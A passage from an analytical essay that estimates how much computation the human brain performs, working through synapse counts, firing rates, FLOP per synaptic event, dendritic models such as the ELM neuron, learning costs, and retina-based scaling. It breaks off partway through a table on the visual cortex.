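The lower figures agree partly because some of the same researchers produced them. Drachman's numbers are based on a 2003 paper led by Bente Pakkenberg. *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* has four authors, and three of them also appear in BioNumbers' author list for the Pakkenberg paper. AI Impacts' starting figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ therefore provides no independent support for Tang and colleagues' 1.65 × 10¹⁴.

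Carlsmith's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses has a different basis. It matches what you get by multiplying 100 billion neurons by the 1,000 to 10,000 connections that, according to a textbook, an average neuron "forms and receives". If that number includes both the synapses a neuron makes and those it receives, the multiplication counts every synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product for this reason. Halving Carlsmith's range would give 0.5 to 5 × 10¹⁴, which fits the counts better.

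### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger sample, 1.05 mm³ of cortex from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman. Surgeons had removed it to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut the sample into 5,019 sections, imaged each with an electron microscope, and used machine learning to trace the cells from section to section and find the synapses.

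The software found 149.9 million synapses. People who checked a selection of axons by eye found that it had missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. Shapson-Coe and colleagues put the corrected total at 152.8 million. Correcting the raw counts only for these missed and false detections gives about 179 million, so the published correction may be too small. The published total works out to about 1.5 × 10⁸ synapses per mm³, roughly half of Tang and colleagues' density and a fifth of the 7 × 10⁸ that Lennie used in his energy budget.

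For each density, the table gives two estimates of the total number of synapses in the cortex. The first is the density multiplied by Tang and colleagues' cortical volume of 590,000 mm³. The second is the number of synapses per neuron multiplied by 16 billion, the previous section's estimate of the number of cortical neurons.

| | Lennie | Tang and colleagues | Shapson-Coe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
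| Neurons per mm³ | 40,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Synapses per neuron | 17,500 | 6,900 | 9,500 |
| Synapses per mm³ | 7 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Cortex total, by volume | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cortex total, by neurons | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

With Lennie's own, smaller cortex of 475,000 mm³, his density gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and the 2024 sample gives 0.7 × 10¹⁴.

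Much of the disagreement is about how tightly neurons are packed, since the totals differ by a factor of almost five when calculated from volume but 2.5 when calculated from neuron count. Counting by neurons also avoids a problem with the 2024 sample, which includes some white matter. White matter contains few synapses, so it lowers synapse density, but it also contains few neurons, so it hardly affects the number of synapses per neuron. White matter can't explain the whole gap between the volume-based totals, because it would have to fill about four-fifths of the sample to bring Lennie's density down that far.

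Lennie's density estimate probably also relies too heavily on other species, because he assumed that synapse density is constant across mammals. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* reports about a billion synapses per mm³ in mouse cortex, nearly seven times the density in the human sample. Tang and colleagues point out that older counting methods may also have raised the estimates, because those methods favoured large synapses and did not correct for shrinkage. Correcting Lennie's figure for 22% shrinkage would lower it to about 5.5 × 10⁸ per mm³.

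The new sample comes from only one place in one person, whose epilepsy or medication may have subtly altered the tissue, although it looked normal under a light microscope. Its density is close to the lowest that Tang and colleagues found in five temporal lobes. Some neuroscientists also still use a figure near Lennie's. For example, the simulation in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 6.6 × 10⁸ throughout the cortex. Still, the most careful sampling and the largest reconstruction both suggest a cortical total closer to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ than 3 × 10¹⁴.

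### Spikes that release nothing

Lennie assumed in his energy budget that half of the spikes reaching a synapse release no neurotransmitter. He called this conservative, because experiments on rat tissue near body temperature had found failure rates below 20% when spikes were infrequent. Human synapses may be reliable too. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* reviews evidence that some have large release sites and large stores of neurotransmitter ready for release.

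Whether to subtract these failures from a brain-compute estimate depends on how a program handles them. The simplest program leaves out the randomness. It multiplies a synapse's strength by its release probability once, in advance, and adds the resulting average effect every time a spike arrives. This takes one addition per arrival, whether or not a real synapse would have released anything. A program that simulates the randomness needs more computation per arrival because it has to draw a random number each time, even when the result is a failure.

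Synaptic transmission failures would save computation only if the program could identify them without having to calculate them. A forecaster who subtracted them anyway would move the hardware date about fourteen months earlier at a 50% failure rate and less than five months earlier at 20%.

The stronger objection is that the randomness may be useful. Carlsmith thinks it probably takes little computation to imitate, since the relevant probability distribution is simple and many models of neural networks leave the randomness out. He suspects that the brain tolerates unreliable synapses mainly because reliable ones take more resources. But Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in complicated ways. If it does, imitating a failed transmission would take more computation, not less. Counting every arrival, as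 Carlsmith does, is the better choice in either case.

A program could save more where one neuron makes several synapses on another, by combining them into a single connection with a single strength. In the raw 2024 reconstruction, this would save only about 4% of the additions, since 96.5% of connections consist of one synapse. But the software often breaks axons into pieces, which hides repeated contacts. Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected one neuron by hand and found 397 partners, one of which received 53 synapses. The average was at least 1.6 synapses per partner, so combining them would save more than a third of the additions. They picked this neuron because it had a very strong connection, so the usual saving is probably smaller. Combining synapses assumes that their positions on the receiving neuron don't matter.

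### Do busier neurons have more synapses?

Forecasters use the average firing rate of neurons in place of the average rate at synapses, and AI Impacts left open how far the two differ. The answer depends on whether faster neurons make more synapses on other cells, because those are the ones their spikes reach. Take two neurons, one of them both faster and better connected:

| | Firing rate | Output synapses | Spikes through synapses per second |
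|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 Hz | 5,000 | 500 |
| Neuron B | 1.9 Hz | 15,000 | 28,500 |
| Together | 1 Hz on average | 20,000 | 29,000 |

The usual method gives 20,000 × 1 Hz = 20,000 events per second, but the actual number is 29,000, an average of 1.45 Hz per synapse. If the quiet neuron had the 15,000 synapses instead, the average would be 0.55 Hz.

For any number of neurons, the correction is:

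- rate at synapses = rate of neurons × (1 + r × V₁ × V₂)

Here r is the correlation between firing rate and number of output synapses, and V₁ and V₂ are their respective standard deviations, each divided by its mean. If the firing rates of the rat neurons that Hromádka and colleagues recorded follow a log-normal distribution, V₁ is about 1.4. If V₂ is 0.5 and r is 0.3, the correction is about 20%, which would move the hardware date four months later. For the correction to double the rate, V₂ and r would have to be much larger, such as V₂ = 1 and r = 0.7.

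The 2024 reconstruction allows a partial check. Inhibitory neurons fire faster than excitatory ones, so if they also made more than their share of synapses, the average rate would be higher across synapses than across neurons. In the sample, about 31% of the neurons that Shapson-Coe and colleagues could classify were inhibitory, and so were 33% of the synapses. With the rates recorded in sleeping patients, 0.3 Hz for excitatory neurons and 2 Hz for inhibitory ones, the average is 0.82 Hz across neurons and 0.86 Hz across synapses. This 4% difference is too small to matter to a forecast. But the check compares only the two types, and busier neurons within each type could still make more synapses. Some of the excitatory synapses also belong to axons from outside the sample.

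Differences between brain regions could have a larger effect. Suppose cortical neurons fire at 1 Hz and the other 70 billion neurons fire at 5 Hz but make a tenth of the synapses. The average firing rate is then 4.3 Hz across neurons but 1.4 Hz across synapses.

Comparing firing rates with synapse counts in individual neurons requires data on both their activity and their wiring. The MICrONS project, whose main results appeared in 2025, has both for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers recorded neurons in a living mouse using a fluorescent indicator of calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, and then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* uses part of this volume to map the connections of inhibitory neurons, but does not make this comparison.

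The volume is large enough to contain all the dendrites of a typical neuron, so an analyst could count the synapses the neuron receives. The synapses it makes are much harder to count because its axon often continues beyond the edge of the volume. To avoid counting them, the analyst could pick synapses at random, trace each back to the neuron that sends the signal, and average the activity of those neurons, counting each neuron as many times as it came up. The analyst could then compare this with the average when each of the same neurons is counted once.

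This would work only for connections that begin and end inside the volume, and only for recorded neurons. Calcium signals also measure firing indirectly and can miss single spikes, so the comparison would give a ratio rather than a rate in Hz. Researchers could therefore use MICrONS to answer AI Impacts' question for local connections in one part of the mouse cortex, but not for the human brain.

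### How much a synapse can store

A synapse's strength can hold information only to the extent that different strengths are distinguishable. Carlsmith cites a 2015 estimate by Thomas Bartol and colleagues of at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. They searched reconstructions of rat hippocampus for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. Dividing the full range of sizes into steps of that precision gives the number of distinguishable strengths.

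Other estimates are mostly lower. Those Carlsmith collected include 0.25 bits, about 1 bit and 3 to 5 bits. A 2013 paper by Subhaneel Lahiri and Surya Ganguli allows for synapses with only two strengths, and in 2019 Anthony Zador suggested "a few" bits. Some of these figures describe how much a network can store per synapse, which is less than the number of strengths would suggest if each memory has to be stored across several synapses.

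AI Impacts (2015) assumed one byte, or 8 bits, per synapse and got a total of 180 to 320 terabytes. It nevertheless estimated that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, following a journalist's account of what computational neuroscientists believe. With the same number of synapses, the total would be 106 to 188 terabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse, or 23 to 40 terabytes at 1 bit.

These totals cover only the synapses' strengths. A computer that copied the brain's wiring would also have to record where each synapse leads. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, nearly eight times Bartol's estimate for the strength. Storing both strengths and destinations would take between 900 and 1,700 terabytes. Artificial neural networks usually avoid storing destinations by arranging their connections in regular grids, so that a number's position in memory determines which units it connects.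 A machine that did the brain's work with a regular layout might need to store only the strengths.

### What the checks would cost

The quickest remaining check is to exclude the white matter from the 2024 sample. Shapson-Coe and colleagues have published the images, the detected synapses and the boundaries of the cortical layers, so an analyst could calculate the synapse density of the cortex alone in a few days. Checking the software's count would take longer. Finding synapses by hand takes about 0.1 hours per cubic micrometre, according to *SynEM*, so 1,000 cubic micrometres, roughly what Tang and colleagues examined in each hemisphere, would take about 100 hours and yield around 150 synapses. Comparing activity with wiring in MICrONS would probably take a month or two, since the analyst would have to correct errors in the traced axons.

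Data from more human brains would require a new experiment. Imaging the 2024 sample took a year, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Repeating Tang and colleagues' method would be far cheaper than another large reconstruction. Most of the benefit would come from taking more blocks per brain, because differences between blocks caused most of the imprecision. The cerebellum and the deep parts of the brain also need to be sampled this way. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, combined electron microscopy with genetic labelling to estimate synapse numbers beyond the region they imaged, but the labelling requires genetically modified animals.

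Existing counts are consistent with a total of about 1.5 to 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the human brain. The low end uses the 2024 sample's synapses per neuron and adds almost nothing for the brain outside the cortex. The high end uses Lennie's cortical total and adds 50% for the rest. This range has almost the same midpoint as Carlsmith's, but it adds about two years of uncertainty to the hardware date, where his adds four. Better counts could remove at most those two years.

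## How much computation stands behind each synaptic signal

Researchers can count synapses and spikes, at least in small samples, but they cannot count the FLOP needed to model a spike through a synapse. That number depends on which of the brain's physical details a program must include to do what people can do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules throughout the brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. At the other extreme, a program could add one number for each spike and ignore everything else. Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail is necessary, partly because some start with a simple model that has worked and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that a simplification is harmless.

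Carlsmith narrows the problem by considering only the signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only if it changes what the neuron sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced those signals could do so without simulating the rest of the chemistry. He separately estimates the computation needed for the effect of a spike at a synapse, each neuron's firing, learning, and other kinds of signal.

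### One addition or a hundred operations

At the low estimate of 1 FLOP per spike, the program only adds the synaptic weight. It doesn't need to multiply because spikes are all-or-nothing. An artificial neural network uses 2 FLOP per connection, because it multiplies the weight by a graded activation and then adds the result. But a graded activation corresponds to a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey, so this comparison suggests fewer than 2 FLOP per spike.

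The main complication is that the effect of a spike takes time. Channels at the synapse open and close over several milliseconds, so the effects of two spikes can overlap, and their timing can determine whether the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to calculate the rise and fall of this effect. Two experts whom Carlsmith consulted thought a program could summarise it with little computation or leave it out. Carlsmith set his high estimate at 100 FLOP, a figure that no measurement specifically supports, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for mechanisms that nobody has identified.

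### The cost of deciding when a neuron fires

A program must also compute when each neuron fires. If it checks each neuron every millisecond, it makes a thousand checks per neuron per second. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but each synapse receives only about one spike per second or fewer, so the number of checks is roughly equal to the number of spikes arriving at synapses. The amount of computation the checks add therefore depends on how complicated each one is.

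| Model of a neuron | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the currents through several types of ion channel, but treats the neuron as a single compartment without branches. Carlsmith bases his high estimate on it, though he thinks it is more than the task requires. Izhikevich claims that his model can produce the same range of firing patterns and needs much less computation.

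Simple models predict fairly well when neurons fire. In one test that Carlsmith cites, a simple model predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within 2 milliseconds. Real neurons are harder to predict. A two-compartment model matched only about half of the spikes of a pyramidal cell in a dish, or 72% after adjusting for how much the cell's own response varied when researchers repeated the same stimulus.

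It is hard to say whether 72% is good enough. A model can get exact spike times wrong without harm if the brain uses only the number of spikes in a short period, but small errors may matter a great deal if the brain uses exact times. Even a model with a high score might miss what matters for the brain's computation, just as someone could predict the volume and common sounds of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

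The best test of a neuron model is whether it can perform the neuron's function, but researchers rarely know what that function is. One exception is a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythm of stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Single-compartment models reproduce the rhythm well, and very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, warned Carlsmith that most models fail to reproduce the circuit's smooth transitions between rhythms. A model that looks adequate can therefore fail when tested on a wider range of behaviour.

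A program might not have to check every neuron every millisecond. Sarpeshkar counted only one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model per spike. If neurons fire at 1 Hz, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain, about a thousandth of the figure in the table.

Carlsmith's budgets for synapses, firing and learning each have an upper limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and so does his total. Adding the three limits would triple the total's limit and move the hardware date about two years later, but he considers the limits too arbitrary to justify that precision.

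### Counting time steps instead of spikes

The 1-to-100 range assumes that synapses need no computation between spikes. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1,000 steps per second, each FLOP per step adds 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, this is a thousand times the computation needed if synapses are updated only when spikes arrive, and it moves the hardware date twelve years later. Disagreements about synapse counts and firing rates all have smaller effects.

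Whether a program needs these updates depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If the weight stays the same, the program has nothing to calculate. If some quantity fades at a fixed rate, the program can wait until the next spike to calculate how far it has faded. The program needs regular updates only if several quantities keep changing one another in such a way that no such shortcut works. A large brain simulation from 2009 updated its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when spikes arrived, so this method is at least practical.

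Counting spikes may still underestimate the computation needed on today's chips, which often spend as much time multiplying by zero as by any other number. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem that better hardware could solve. He is less sure how precise the timing must be. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and if the whole brain needed such short steps, the time-step estimate would rise by another factor of a hundred.

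### What dendrites add

The simplest neuron models treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body. Real dendrites can also change the inputs on the way. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

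Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, argued that the shape of a dendrite limits how much computation this can add. If each branch adds up its own inputs and then transforms the sum, the extra work is small. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per transformation:

- without branches: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
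- with ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) for the branches, plus 10 + 10 at the cell body = 1,120 FLOP

Ten branches increase the computation by only 11%. A tree cannot have more of these transformations than it has inputs, so the computation can increase at most about elevenfold.

However, this comparison assumes that the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. At 1 Hz, only about one of them receives a spike each millisecond, so a program that processes only inputs with spikes would use 1 FLOP where the example uses 1,000. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would then add 1,000 FLOP, a thousandfold increase. Amodei's argument therefore supports the time-step estimate much better than it supports the range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Dendrites could raise the computation per spike well above that range unless a program can also skip branches that receive no input.

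### Seven layers to imitate one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated a neuron with dendrites is by training artificial neural networks to imitate one. They used an existing simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the deeper part of the cortex. The simulation divides the cell into many compartments and calculates the electrical activity in each. They sent random spikes into it through 1,278 input channels and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the output spikes every millisecond. They then trained networks to predict both from the inputs.

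The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each, and about 10 million parameters. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.991. This means that if one millisecond is randomly chosen from those in which the neuron fired and another from those in which it did not, the network gives the higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

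Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a type of synaptic channel whose current depends on the local voltage. Without NMDA currents in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith, working from the 2020 preprint, calculated what the larger network would cost for a whole brain:

- 9.2 million multiplications, each with an addition, per simulated millisecond ≈ 2 × 10⁷ FLOP
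- × 1,000 milliseconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron
- × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain

This is 20,000 times the top of his own range. With the prices in the baseline calculation, it would delay the $1,000 brain-equivalent computer from 2036 to 2053.

He did not treat the result as strong evidence. It came from a single unpublished study, the network had to match individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and Beniaguev and his colleagues thought a smaller network might do as well. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a more direct test: teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be much stronger evidence for a high estimate.

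### The same neuron with 8,000 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used data published by Beniaguev and his colleagues and matched the same simulated neuron with a smaller network, which had about 8,000 parameters instead of 10 million.

They suspected that the earlier network was large because its design was poorly suited to the problem. It had no memory, so at every millisecond it had to reconstruct the neuron's state from recent inputs. Their model, the ELM neuron, carries its state forward in about 20 memory units. Each input spike leaves a trace that fades within milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer uses these traces and the current contents of the memory units to update the units, each of which fades at its own rate. The model then uses the memory units to predict the neuron's voltage and its chance of spiking.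 A version called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs in 45 groups, much as the branches of a dendrite might.

| Model | Parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire (a standard simple model) | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Branch-ELM, smallest successful version | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| ELM | about 53,000 | above 0.991 |
| LSTM (a general-purpose network with memory) | about 266,000 | above 0.991 |
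| Seven-layer network without memory | about 10 million | 0.991 |

Even a general-purpose network with memory needed only a fortieth of the original number of parameters, so much of the apparent complexity came from the choice of network. The Branch-ELM results also support Amodei's picture of dendrites, since simple addition within each branch was good enough. But the neuron is not trivial, because accuracy fell sharply when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer or used fewer than about 10 memory units. The standard simple model also ranked pairs of moments wrongly ten times as often as the successful networks.

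The number of parameters gives a rough estimate of the FLOP a model needs. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, which agrees with Carlsmith's figure. By the same rule, the 8,104-parameter model needs about 16,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. This is about 1/1,200 of the earlier estimate and moves the date from 2053 to 2041.

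Modeling every neuron as a large pyramidal cell also exaggerates the total, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cerebellar granule cells with a handful of synapses each. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a date of about 2038. This figure could be too low, because it leaves out the rest of the brain and because an average human cortical neuron has several times as many synapses as the simulated cell has input channels. But it may also be too high, because more than half of the model's parameters are synaptic weights, which an efficient program could skip when no spike arrives. The figure is close to the top of Carlsmith's range, so the simulated cell is no longer much reason to expect a requirement of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

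However, it does not support the bottom of his range. For a cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, the 8,104-parameter model uses about 1,600 FLOP per spike through synapse. That is far below the 2 million for the seven-layer network, but sixteen times his upper figure of 100. A simpler model might still be enough for the brain's work, since the accuracy target of 0.991 came from the earlier study, not from a task. Spieler and colleagues point out that the necessary size depends on what counts as a good fit, and that a real neuron does not have to imitate another neuron.

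Nearly all of the training runs, including those for the simulated neuron, took less than a day on one graphics processor. Few other questions about brain computation have offered such a large reduction in an upper estimate for so little work, although Carlsmith had already discounted that estimate.

Researchers have since built networks of ELM neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks in which the number of neurons and the number of memory units per neuron can vary separately, while the number of synapses per neuron stays fixed. Such networks could show whether a task benefits from complicated neurons or whether a larger number of simple ones can do it with the same total FLOP. That would be better evidence about the brain's computational requirements than a more accurate model of a single cell.

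### The cost of learning

The estimates for synapses and firing leave out changes in the brain over time. But people can learn new tasks, so a program that matches everything the brain can do must also learn. Carlsmith considers the computation needed for learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate, but he keeps it within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse for three main reasons.

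Much of the physical change involved in learning is slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines disappear and regrow over two weeks. At 5%, and with one spike per second at each synapse, about 24 million spikes arrive for each spine replaced. Even if simulating a replacement took a million FLOP, it would add only 0.04 FLOP per spike. This argument does not apply to all learning, because some synapses change strength within a fraction of a second, and some changes depend on timing differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. Even a slow change may depend on chemical quantities that a program would have to update continually.

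The learning methods that researchers have proposed for the brain are mostly cheap:

| Learning method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to activity on both sides of it | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
| Gradient descent, the usual method in machine learning | about twice the cost of running the network without learning |
| Benna-Fusi model, in which each synapse stores changes on several timescales | 2 to 30 times the cost of a model with one number per synapse |

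The Benna-Fusi model addresses a trade-off in learning. If synapses change easily, new memories overwrite old ones, but if they are rigid, the network learns slowly. When other researchers implemented the model in an artificial network by adding 30 variables per synapse, the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Methods that use information about how each adjustment affects the others need far more computation, but Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them. The weakness of this comparison is that nobody knows how the brain learns, and it learns some things from much less data than artificial networks need.

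A third reason is that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, according to Lennie's energy budget. If computation followed energy use, learning could at most double the total computation. It may not follow energy use very closely, though, because chemical reactions that use almost no energy can take a great deal of computation to simulate.

The most direct challenge came from the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. Neurons have many more ion channels than synapses, so counting spikes through synapses could greatly underestimate the computation required. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but does not think ignorance alone is a reason to raise his best guess.

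### Glia and slow chemical signals

The brain also contains glia, cells that support neurons and influence how they communicate, and it uses many chemicals that spread more widely than ordinary neurotransmitters. Some clearly affect behaviour. In zebrafish, for example, glial cells called astrocytes help the animal abandon an action that is not working. But a brain-compute estimate depends on how much computation glia and these chemicals add to what the neurons already require.

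Glia and neuropeptides probably add little computation. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each one took as much computation as a neuron, the total would no more than double. Glia also use far less energy, about 3% as much per cell as neurons according to one estimate. Neuropeptides, a large family of slow chemical signals, often act on whole groups of cells, and a neuron may need to fire several hundred spikes to release a single packet of them.

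Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells, are more likely to add a lot of computation. They work within a fraction of a millisecond, so a program might have to update them at every time step. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, they would then need as much computation as all chemical synapses even if they were only a thousandth as common. Carlsmith leaves them out of the estimate mainly because most experts treat their role as minor.

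### Can anyone defend a number?

Some neuroscientists think it is too early to make such an estimate. Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that dendrites alone might add one to five orders of magnitude, and that he had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, recommended planning for the worst case until researchers know which simplifications are safe. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, often for good reasons.

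In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. If they fail on a chip that engineers understand completely, they may also reveal little about which details matter in the brain. Published successes with simple neuron models may mislead too, since researchers publish the cases in which such models work, and the remaining neurons may need complicated ones.

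Carlsmith agrees that the evidence is weak, but he separates doing neuroscience from forecasting its results. A neuroscientist can wait for proof before accepting a simplification, but a forecaster who declines to choose a number still has to plan as if some number were true. Planning for the worst case means choosing a very high one.

Ignorance can also make an estimate too high. Carlsmith imagines someone applying his method to a V100 graphics processor without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting individual neurons and synapses may likewise be too fine-grained. In recordings from networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, which suggests that many neurons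 carry overlapping information.

The sceptics are right that 1 to 100 FLOP is not a measured range with a known chance of containing the true value. But their argument does not show that the true value is above the range, and the chip example shows how it could be well below it.

### What simulation can settle and what it cannot

Most whole-brain figures come from multiplying the computation estimated for one type of neuron by 100 billion. Estimating each major cell type separately would be more accurate and could be done as desk research. Researchers could also use the published code for the ELM neuron to count its FLOP exactly, instead of assuming two per parameter.

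The most useful reanalysis might be to train ELM neurons to many levels of accuracy and plot how much computation each level requires. If a slightly lower accuracy target cuts the computation tenfold, then the high estimates depend mostly on an arbitrary target. Researchers could then build some networks from neurons that need little computation and others from neurons that need a lot, and compare how well they perform the same task. They could also repeat the imitation experiment with other simulated cells, especially human ones and the cerebellum's Purkinje cells. Carlsmith would have looked next at whether a program could treat groups of neurons as single units, a question that existing recordings could partly answer.

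All the imitation experiments copy a simulation, so even a perfect copy omits anything important that the simulated pyramidal cell leaves out. The simulated cell also received random inputs, while some effects in dendrites appear only when spikes arrive at nearby synapses at nearly the same time. Nobody knows how often this happens in a working brain. Simulation can therefore show that an estimate is higher than a given model requires, but not that the model is good enough.

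That would take new experiments in living animals. Researchers would need to record a neuron's output and the inputs across its whole dendritic tree while the animal does something that depends on that neuron. They can already activate single dendritic spines in a dish, even several in sequence, but not all of a neuron's synapses at once. Current methods also can't measure how ion channels change during learning, so Kording's suggestion will be hard to test.

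## Estimates that do not count operations: vision, energy limits and communication

A forecaster who doubts every figure for the computation behind a synapse can still check the brain's total with three other methods that Carlsmith considers. The functional method takes software that already does the work of one part of the brain and scales its FLOP/s up to the whole. The limit method calculates the most computation that physics allows on the brain's energy supply. The communication method compares the traffic between neurons with the speed at which computers move data. All three avoid counting operations at synapses, but they rely on other guesses, some of them worse than the guesses about synapses.

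### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. It sends the result to the brain along the optic nerve, which contains the axons of about a million neurons called ganglion cells. The retina's inputs are images and its outputs are spikes in those axons, so it is easier to compare with a program than most of the brain is.

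Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that a program needs 10⁹ calculations per second to do the same. More recent deep neural networks predict when the retina's ganglion cells will fire, and scaling them up to a million cells gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. To extend a retina estimate to the whole brain, Carlsmith multiplies it by 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether he compares the two by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

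| Retina model | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection (Moravec) | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Deep networks that predict ganglion cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

The scaling factor accounts for three orders of magnitude in each row, which corresponds to twelve years in the date when hardware becomes affordable. But before scaling, the two rows' estimates for the retina differ by four to five orders of magnitude.

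Moravec's figure is probably too low because the retina does more than he assumed. It can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting, and signal when something expected does not appear. The deep networks may be larger than necessary, and Carlsmith is very unsure of the estimates based on them, which depend heavily on the size of the image. These networks do not fully reproduce the retina either, although they outperform various other models on natural images.

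The ELM neuron did an earlier network's job with about 1/1,200 of the computation, so the networks that model the retina may also be larger than they need to be. If they could shrink as much, the whole-brain estimates based on them would fall to about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, almost exactly Carlsmith's baseline. Someone could test this in weeks by training small networks with memory on existing recordings of ganglion cells.

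Even with a perfect model of the retina, it would be hard to scale from the retina to the whole brain, because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain, changes less with experience, and has to fit inside an eye. Carlsmith treats the deep-network estimates as weak evidence that his baseline range is too low.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, gives a second comparison. Neural networks trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories roughly match human accuracy. They are also among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, though nobody trained them to predict it.

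Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The rest of the calculation is one multiplication and one division:

- FLOP/s for the brain = 10¹⁰ × extra computation for human-level recognition ÷ share of the brain that does the recognising

He estimates that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and that V1, its first area, has 0.3% to 3%. He then guesses how much of that tissue's capacity is used for tasks like image classification.

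| | Share of visual cortex in use | Share of the brain | Extra computation | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
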